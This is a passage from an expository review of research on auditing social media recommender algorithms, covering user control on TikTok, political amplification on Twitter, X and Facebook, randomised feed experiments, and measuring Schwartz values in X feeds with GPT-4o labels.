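Changing one's ratings had much less effect when recommendations were more random. In the researchers' model, the chance of recommending a film is proportional to e^(β × score), where a higher β means less randomness. They measured the gain from changing one's ratings as "lift", the film's new probability of being recommended divided by its old one. Lifts were around 1,000 at β = 5 but mostly just above 1 at β = 0.8. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers write that more randomness increases reachability, but their reported results support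 the opposite.

A large lift doesn't always mean more control, though. Suppose a system chooses between two films. Ben's new ratings raise the score of the film he wants from 1 to 2, while the other film's score stays at 2.

| β | Chance before | Chance after | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50% | 75 |

Ben ends up with the same chance of seeing the film in both systems. The lift is larger in the second because he started with almost no chance there.

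To calculate reachability exactly, an auditor needs to search through every possible set of ratings. If she can't see inside the system, she can change the ratings slightly, observe how the probability changes, and keep adjusting them in the direction that raises it. This black-box method found smaller gains in reachability than a method with full access. On a live platform she can test only a few patterns of behaviour. If one of them brings up dog videos, she has shown that Ben can reach them, but if none does, another pattern might still work.

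Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested a related kind of control on TikTok, users' ability to get rid of a topic. They trained accounts to receive videos on a topic and then tried different ways of discouraging it. To make the comparison fair, they used "account cloning", which produces several copies of an account with the same starting history. If one copy skips the videos and another marks them "Not Interested", a difference between their later feeds comes from those actions or from chance.

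TikTok's algorithm responded both to indirect signals, such as viewing behaviour, and to explicit ones. "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok had hidden it where users would not expect it. Users find it by pressing and holding on a video, according to Northeastern University (2026), where some of the researchers work. When the accounts stopped using "Not Interested", the unwanted topic could return within minutes, and it came to dominate many of the feeds again.

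These users might have considerable power over their feeds by Sharma and colleagues' measure, because some sequence of actions does remove the topic for a while. But they have to find the button and keep pressing it. An auditor who wants to know how much control people have in practice should therefore test only actions that an ordinary user would plausibly take, and check whether the effect lasts.

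### Telling the causes of a skew apart

Suppose 60% of the political videos that a new account receives favour party A. The feed would look the same whether 60% of the political videos on the platform favour A, the two parties post equally often but viewers watch A's videos longer, or someone at the company raised A's scores.

To test the first explanation, an auditor would need to count the available videos, as in Kyrgyzstan, but few outsiders can do this. The TikTok team could compare the feed only with videos it knew about.

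Testing the second requires a record of how users respond. Public likes and comments help, but the most important signals may be private. Even a complete record would not absolve the designers of responsibility, because they chose which responses to reward.

The designs differ in what they can rule out.

| Design | What it can rule out as the cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched accounts with opposite politics | Differences in how the two groups behave after training | What people post, how other users respond, and the formula |
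| Simulated feeds based on popularity | The kinds of popularity that the auditor can measure | Private signals such as viewing time |
| Counterfactual bots | The user's later choices | Earlier recommendations, other users' behaviour and the formula |
| One person's ranked feed beside her feed of followed accounts | Differences between people | Whether her own reactions or the weights on them matter more |

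None of these designs can isolate the effect of the designers' choices, because none of them changes the ranking rule. However an auditor varies the accounts, the same weights, trained on the same users' behaviour, produce every feed she records. Separating the designers' choices from users' behaviour requires changing the ranking rule while keeping the users and the available posts the same, as randomised experiments with real users do.

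## Randomised experiments on real feeds

Researchers can test a ranking rule the way companies A/B test a change, by randomly assigning users to different rules. Outsiders can do this without a platform's help by paying users to change a setting, rearranging the feed with a browser extension before the user sees it, or building their own feed on an open network such as Bluesky.

### Twitter's control group

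When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group with a sample of users with the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and mid-August 2020. A post counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They expressed the difference between the groups as amplification, where 100% means a party's posts reached twice as large a share of the ranked group as of the chronological group.

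Ranking amplified every major party, but in six of the seven countries it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference could have been due to chance.

Individual politicians' amplification varied enormously, but it had no significant connection with their party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked one. In the chronological feed, no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200 people. If ranking shows both of party A's politicians to the same 200 people, the party still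 reaches 200, and its amplification is zero. If ranking shows party B's politicians to different people, the party reaches 400, and its amplification is 100%.

The study also found that far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country, contrary to a common belief. When American news outlets were classified using ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones and the right very slightly over the left. The results differed somewhat with ratings from another organisation, Ad Fontes Media, mainly because the two organisations disagreed about which outlets were on the left.

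The algorithm indirectly affected the control group, whose members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share. This probably made the two groups more alike and the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking over the years, so the study describes the algorithm as it was in mid-2020.

### Why the right gained

In a statement accompanying the study, Twitter said it had identified what was happening but finding out why was much harder. The company considered amplification a problem if it came from "how the algorithm is constructed" rather than from how people interacted with it.

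Researchers at New York University soon proposed an explanation based on how people interact. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), by the university's Center for Social Media and Politics, used a 10% sample of Twitter to study members of Congress. For each post, the researchers calculated

ratio = (quotes + replies − retweets) ÷ (quotes + replies + retweets)

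A post with 60 replies, 20 quotes and 20 retweets scores (80 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.6. A high score usually means people are arguing with the post or mocking it instead of sharing it. The two highest scorers were Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, Democratic senators who often blocked their own party's bills. The next 18 were all Republicans. If Twitter's formula counted a mocking reply as engagement, replies from critics may have helped conservative politicians' posts reach more people.

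The researchers didn't show that the algorithm worked this way, and their data came from one country in 2021, so they can't use it to explain what happened in Canada or Britain in 2020. Even if their explanation is right, Twitter's distinction doesn't settle who was responsible, because users wrote the replies but designers decided that any reply should raise a post's score, whatever the reply said.

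### Engagement against what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* looked at what posts contained and how people felt about them. In February 2023, the researchers collected two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users, rather than assigning users to different feeds. One feed contained the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

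The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings of posts vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger in the post, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
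| Reader's view of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people posts they said they wanted, but it did worse on political posts. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed. For political posts, then, the algorithm put what people did ahead of what they said they wanted.

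The researchers next built a third feed from the same posts, ranked by whether participants said they wanted to see more posts like these. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and posts that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A designer who wanted to respect users' stated wishes would therefore build a different feed from a designer who wanted people to hear their opponents.

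The researchers reduced this conflict with a small change, using hostility to break ties between posts that a user wanted equally. Hostile posts became much less common, and users did not see more posts from their own side. But the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of those. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

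### The 2020 Meta election experiment

These results don't show that a ranked feed changes anyone's politics in a lasting way. Participants gave their opinions just after reading each post, and the feeling may have passed within hours.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested for longer-lasting effects. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and followed them for up to three months. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andy Guess, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes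 either.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected to the experiment's timing in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, while the experiment was still running, Facebook made a series of emergency changes to its ranking to slow false claims of voter fraud. Those changes affected the ranked feed that the researchers were comparing with a chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the results could therefore mislead readers about how the algorithm normally treats misinformation.

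This is a serious objection to any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm keeps misinformation down, but a weaker one to the result on attitudes. An unusually clean ranked feed might have hidden a harmful effect of the usual feed, but nobody has shown that it did. The experiment also tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

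*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and the reverse. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks that summer. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for a final survey.

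This produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
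|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Every effect of switching on was statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off was. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, since the switching-off experiment was three times as large. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

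The first experiment's estimates are imprecise. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, which guards against singling out chance results, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Costa calls effects of this size "small but meaningful" in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University. The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

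### What changed in the feed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm therefore promoted conservative content relative to the accounts these people followed, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. This is unsurprising, since 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

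The largest change was in the types of account shown. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The algorithm also chose more popular posts, which averaged about 13,200 likes each, compared with 2,800.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. Suppose Ben turns the algorithm on, sees a conservative activist he likes, and follows her. If he later returns to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts. In the experiment, people who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following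 much the same accounts as before.

This would also explain the Meta result, because Facebook's users had built up their lists of friends and pages under an algorithm for years before the experiment removed it. It also fits an earlier finding that leaving Facebook in 2018 made people less polarised, since people who leave stop seeing the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's selections.

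But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. The study also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so the full sequence in Ben's case combines findings from two different groups, which may not react alike. X used the ranked feed by default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were older and better educated on average and used X more for news. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for such differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality traits such as a desire for control.

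### Did people comply, and who dropped out?

The researchers couldn't watch most participants' screens. In the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, 89% were using their assigned feed when the researchers checked. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random assignment but tends to understate the effect of using the feed. A separate estimate for people who complied gave similar results.

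Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last. Dropouts can bias an experiment if, say, liberals who dislike the algorithmic feed leave and conservatives stay. People who had to change feeds were 1.8 percentage points more likely to drop out than those who didn't, a gap that might be due to chance. The results also held when the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted them.

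Four experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all thought the work was rigorous but warned against assuming the same result elsewhere. They differed more in how they explained it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever political content is engaging, which in that place and year happened to be conservative. He saw the change in attitudes as a by-product of competition for attention, not evidence that the system has an ideology. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, put more emphasis on the demotion of traditional media, which leaves room for more radical voices. On either account, the same algorithm might favour the left in a country where the left had the more engaging activists.

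### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts, whereas switching between feeds changes everything about the ranking at once. Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed, and a large language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

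The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days in the summer of 2024. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more for another, while control groups kept X's order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the recent growth in American partisan hostility. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

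Anger and sadness also changed as expected while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment did not show this. Nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

The experiment shows that a ranking rule can make opposing partisans like each other either more or less. It doesn't show what X's own rule does, because the researchers designed both alternative rules themselves. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts of all kinds got more than other posts. A formula that ranks by engagement might therefore spread hostility by promoting political posts in general.

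The effect on engagement also matters to a company. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people shown less hostile political content spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

A larger test suggests that the effect on use depends on the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Daily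 use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on their well-being or knowledge of the news.

### Ranking also changes what people post

All these experiments change the feeds of a small number of readers and barely affect what people post. An activist whose angry posts reach millions will not notice that a thousand people in a study have stopped seeing them, so she has no reason to write differently. If X changed the rule for everyone, she would notice within days and would have a reason to change what she writes.

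Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research has neglected the effect of ranking on what people post. People learn which posts spread and adjust what they write, which gradually changes the material available to everyone. A study could therefore correctly find that an algorithm has no effect on readers' beliefs even as it slowly makes the whole platform worse. The political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar point about the Meta studies, arguing that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

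*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a paper in economic theory, treats exposure as compensation for creators. In its model, the platform can't observe how talented creators are or how hard they work, so it rewards good posts with a larger audience. Creators below a certain level of ability receive only an audience. Above that level, the platform stops increasing the audience and pays money instead. On this view, the weights in a ranking formula also help determine how creators are rewarded.

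The argument also changes what a comparison with the chronological baseline measures. If years of engagement ranking have led politicians to write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. The comparison then measures only the extra anger that ranking adds today, and leaves out the anger that it has already led people to produce.

Direct evidence that feeds change what people post is much harder to find than evidence of their effects on readers. One example is the European parties' statement to Facebook that they had turned negative because of its formula, but they had an interest in saying so. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that rewarded engagement exposed people to more toxic posts than one designed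 to reduce the influence of politically extreme accounts, but it didn't significantly change what participants posted. The experiment provides little evidence for or against Clementson's argument, because it changed what participants read and not how many people saw their posts, so their reward for being outrageous stayed the same.

Simulations can cover a whole platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* modelled how Italians retweeted politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When the researchers simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. A trial that surveys individuals about their attitudes would miss both changes. But the model treats the politicians' posts as fixed, so it too can't show how politicians would have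 adapted.

To test how ranking affects what people post, a platform could stop counting replies when it ranks posts from a random half of its political accounts, tell the accounts' owners, and see whether their posts become less provocative over the following year. Alternatively, it could change the rule for whole communities whose members mostly follow each other, so that writers and readers experience the change together.

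### An effect is not an intention

Even a well-measured effect can be a poor guide to a designer's aims, because it can be the opposite of what the designer intended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the randomly chosen users who received this boost.

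Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. It had little chance to correct this, because people can't respond to videos they don't see. During the campaign, users watched celebrity videos, so the system learned that they liked them and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. Overall use stayed higher for weeks. An auditor who saw only this increase would have concluded that the company had found a way to keep people awake.

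Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right on X in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, so he can't be the only cause of such a skew. The study by Gauthier and colleagues also took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. But the earlier finding doesn't rule out his influence, because the two studies measured different things, the reach of legislators in seven countries and the leaning of posts in American feeds, and the algorithm changed in between. The earlier skew could have continued for the same reasons, or a new one could have replaced it. Musk's reported intervention to boost his own posts shows that an owner could change the ranking, but not that he tilted it towards conservatives in general.

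The alternative feeds differ in that their designers state their aims. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady said his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only evening out the influence of different users. Evening out influence is still a judgement about what makes a feed good, and someone who thinks that experts, or people with urgent news, deserve more attention than others would reject it.

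The experiments on X and Facebook establish that the choice of ranking rule affects what people see and sometimes what they think. But they compare complete systems, so they can't show which design decisions produced the effect. A company could find out by removing one term at a time from its ranking rule. If the right's advantage disappeared when replies stopped counting, that would strongly support the explanation from New York University, and the designers would have to decide whether to put replies back. If the advantage survived the removal of every engagement term that could plausibly favour one side, an auditor would have good reason to look for a rule that somebody wrote to favour the right.

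## Measuring the values expressed in a feed

The audits described so far mostly tested for political slant, hostility or the dominance of one language. A feed could pass them all and still show far more posts about getting rich than about looking after other people. To detect that, an auditor needs a list of values, a way to find them in posts, and a way to add up the results across a feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on X in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using a list from psychology.

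### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* traces his theory to a 1970s survey by Milton Rokeach, in which people ranked 18 life goals and 18 ways of behaving. Schwartz and a colleague found that such values form a circle. The closer two values are on the circle, the more likely someone who cares about one is to care about the other.

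Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while opposite values conflict. Someone who moves abroad for the excitement will probably also enjoy making her own decisions, but she may have to give up some family traditions. The current version of the theory has 19 values in four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, hedonism |
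| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

In Schwartz's circle of values, conservation (keeping things stable) lies opposite openness to change, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz also divides the circle into values with a personal focus, such as hedonism, and values with a social focus, such as caring.

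The theory is mainly about how values relate to each other, which *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* separates from how much each person cares about them. Ana might put tradition first and Ben might put it last, but the theory predicts that both will find tradition hard to combine with constant novelty. An auditor can therefore use the circle to name the values in a feed, but not to decide which values the feed ought to promote.

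### From labels to value strength

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected posts from people's "For You" feeds, which X ranks, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each post. They gave the model the post's text, images and links, definitions of the 19 values, and two example posts they had labelled themselves. For each value, the model returned a whole number from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed). A post that opposes a value also gets 0, so a post mocking tradition gets the same score for tradition as one that has nothing to do with it.

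The researchers then combined the labels into a figure for the whole feed, called value strength:

value strength = Σ x_i / log2(i + 2)

Here x_i is the label of the post in position i, counting from zero. The formula divides the first post's label by 1, the second's by 1.58 and the third's by 2, because people are more likely to notice posts near the top. If three posts have labels of 3, 0 and 3 for caring, the feed's value strength for caring is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 3/2 = 4.5. If the first two posts swap places, the value strength falls to 0/1 + 3/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.4.

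Each feed in the study had 20 posts. A feed's strength for a given value would be about 7 if every post scored 1 for that value, and about 42 if every post scored 6.

### What the feeds contained

In the feeds of 47 American users, values with a personal focus had an average strength of 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. Hedonism was the strongest at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. Even hedonism was fairly weak, since a feed would reach 8.86 if every post were labeled about 1.3 out of 6 for hedonism.

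These 47 people had also set 19 sliders, one for each value, anywhere from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system used the settings as weights in a ranking score, and a post's labels replaced the predicted responses. Suppose Ana's video of the closed bridge is labeled 3 for caring and 4 for stimulation. If Ben sets caring to 1, stimulation to −0.5 and everything else to 0, the video scores 3 − 2 = 1.

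The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order. This means about 53% of pairs of posts are in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values that users want to see.

The figure doesn't quite show that. A correlation near zero means the two orders are unrelated, and sorting the posts by length would probably also give a figure near zero. X had also selected all of the posts, and if it favoured ones that matched Ben's values at that stage, comparing only the order could miss it.

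The sliders are also an imperfect record of people's values. Users' settings correlated at 0.39 on average with their answers to a standard values questionnaire. In separate interviews, one person had turned up the "achievement" slider to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down because they expected people on X to amplify the worst of any discussion about it.

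### Can people recognise their own values?

If GPT-4o's labels are valid, people should be able to tell when a feed favours a value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American X users.

In the first, 141 people filled in the values questionnaire. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's own feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. They showed each person the top 20 from this ranking beside the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which, and asked which feed contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better with caring (89.7%) than with self-directed action (62.0%), and no better than chance with interpersonal conformity.

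In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more than one. Overall, they were right 63.4% of the time, as they would be if they saw the difference about a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

The labels therefore capture something users can see, especially for one value at a time. But users' ability to tell which of two feeds expresses more caring doesn't confirm that X's feed contains more hedonism than caring, or that X's algorithm is the reason.

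### Presence and amplification

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that engagement feeds "prioritize individualistic values", but they had no baseline of unranked posts. Every post they measured came from X's "For You" feed. A follow-up test compared value-ranked feeds with randomly shuffled ones, but X had already chosen the shuffled posts too.

Hedonism may have been the strongest value because people post a lot of jokes, meals and holidays. X's ranking would not have amplified it if its strength in an unranked feed were also 8.86. If the unranked figure were 12, the ranking would have reduced it by 26%, and hedonism could still be the strongest value in the feed.

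Many of the same researchers had already collected data with a baseline in the autumn 2024 Stanford study of 715 X users. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed. The numbers in the table are regression coefficients, not percentages, and a positive one means that posts expressing the value were more likely to reach the feed.

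| Group of values | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

X amplified individualist values as a group slightly more than collectivist ones (0.023 against 0.002), which agrees with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' claim. But the three values it amplified most were rule conformity, societal security and tradition, which all have a social focus. Social values looked weak when measured by value strength, so an auditor who relied on that measure alone would have missed the largest effect.

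Political conservatives tend to hold conservation values, so this result may reflect the same rightward skew that other audits found. A researcher could test this by checking whether X also amplifies these values in posts unrelated to politics.

The researchers found a fairly weak mismatch between users' own values and the values that X amplified. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X amplified. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

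They had little direct evidence for their suspicion that replies cause much of this mismatch. Their 961 labelled reactions came from 149 people and included only about 65 replies, if replies made up 6.8% of them as in the study overall. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, provided better support in a response that appears in Gault's article. He confirmed that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and said that X had greatly reduced the problem by giving replies extra weight on friends' posts. The 2024 results may therefore no longer describe X's feed.

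The baseline has limits too. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out that X's two feeds differ in which posts they can contain as well as in how they order them, because "For You" includes posts from strangers. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only posts from followed accounts, so their results don't cover strangers' posts. Repeating the study may also be harder now. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X had begun ranking the "Following" feed as well.

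### How visible is a value in a post?

People often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans labeled 5,211 posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed universal concern but not tradition. They disagreed about humility, as some thought the post reminded readers to be humble about judging others and some saw little humility in it.

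The average rank correlation between two people's labels for the same post was only 0.20. This measure is harsh because most labels are zero and a small change can reorder the rest. With no special training, GPT-4o's labels matched people's even less closely, at 0.165. Training it on 600 posts that people had labelled fairly consistently raised the correlation to 0.294, and adjusting its predictions to each person, using answers to 25 calibration questions, raised it further to 0.334. The 2026 study with the baseline used this improved method, but the study that measured value strength did not.

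Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend their labels with a different test. On average, GPT-4o's labels were 0.95 points away from the average human label, while a single human rater's were 1.07 points away. This is limited evidence that the labels are accurate, because a model can get a small error by giving low labels to values that are rare. For example, the human ratings for dominance averaged less than 0.5, so a program that always answered zero would have had an error below 0.5, smaller than GPT-4o's error of 0.60.

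Raters' own values and politics also affect the scores. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than other raters to see hedonism and stimulation, the two values that ranked highest in the X feeds. A different panel of raters could therefore give the same feed different scores.

Some of what a post expresses depends on who wrote it. "Family comes first" can mean something different when a grandmother says it than when a candidate for office does, but the labelling method doesn't take the author into account.

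### Alexandria's longer list

Nineteen values may be too few. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces a browser extension that lets people re-rank their X feed using 78 values from six existing lists. Three of the lists come from general research on human values and needs: Rokeach's survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The other three cover recommender systems, communities on Reddit, and Weibo, a Chinese social network.

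The six lists contained 145 values. The researchers first removed those that a model could not identify in a single post, which left 111. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts, keeping whichever name came first in their list. A language model labels each post as expressing a value strongly, weakly or not at all. In a check on 12 of the values, it agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present.

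In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list. Kolluri and colleagues then randomly gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists. People who had only the list containing "equality" gave equality an average weight of 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the full library, the average was 0.07, perhaps because people could choose more specific values such as tolerance or empathy instead. An auditor would therefore conclude either that people want much more equality in their feeds or that they hardly care about it, depending on which figure the auditor used.

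A longer list doesn't help with values that belong to a feed as a whole. The researchers removed "diversity of content," for example, because no single post can be diverse. Giving a whole audience some culture in common, the aim behind the commonality measure, also can't be judged from a single post. Epstein told Gault that many people probably want a diverse mix of posts, and that this might not be on the 19-value wheel.

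Alexandria and the slider system also share a practical limit, since both can only rearrange posts that X has already picked.

### Is a universal list a cultural assumption?

The participants in all of these studies were American. Schwartz developed the original version of his theory with 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and later research has found the circle in many societies. This is good evidence that people in different places see similar tensions between these values. It can't show that the list is complete, because a questionnaire measures only the values it includes.

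According to *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Schwartz considered including spirituality in his list of values but left it out because its meaning varied across cultures. That makes sense for a list meant to compare countries, but it means that a value can be central to life in many places and still be missing because people understand it differently. Filial piety, or duty to one's parents, is another difficult case. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of ways to measure personality, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's values and 13 that measured filial piety separately. A model using Schwartz's list might label some posts about caring for an ageing father as tradition and others as caring or dependability, so an auditor would not see that the posts had a value in common.

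The labelling model may add bias. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that popular language models tend to reflect Western values, and note that this bias is hard to detect here because no label is objectively correct. Training the model on human labels doesn't remove the problem if all the raters are American. Auditors could look for the bias by having people in several countries label the same posts and comparing each country's labels with the model's.

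The choice of list could matter a great deal outside the United States. In Algeria, Escher and colleagues found that YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. Schwartz's definition of tradition includes religious tradition, so a model would probably score those videos high on tradition, as it would videos of folk dancing or a grandmother's recipes. The audit would then report a very traditional feed, and many viewers might say it had misunderstood the purpose of the recitations.

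## Proposals for choosing a recommender's values openly

A list of values helps an auditor describe a feed, but somebody still has to decide which values the feed should favour. At most companies, employees decide this in private. Proposals for deciding more openly differ mainly in who would decide: designers following a published method, the groups a recommender affects, each user, or outside developers offering rival feeds. Another proposal is to rank posts by a rule that opposing groups could all accept.

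### Designers with a method

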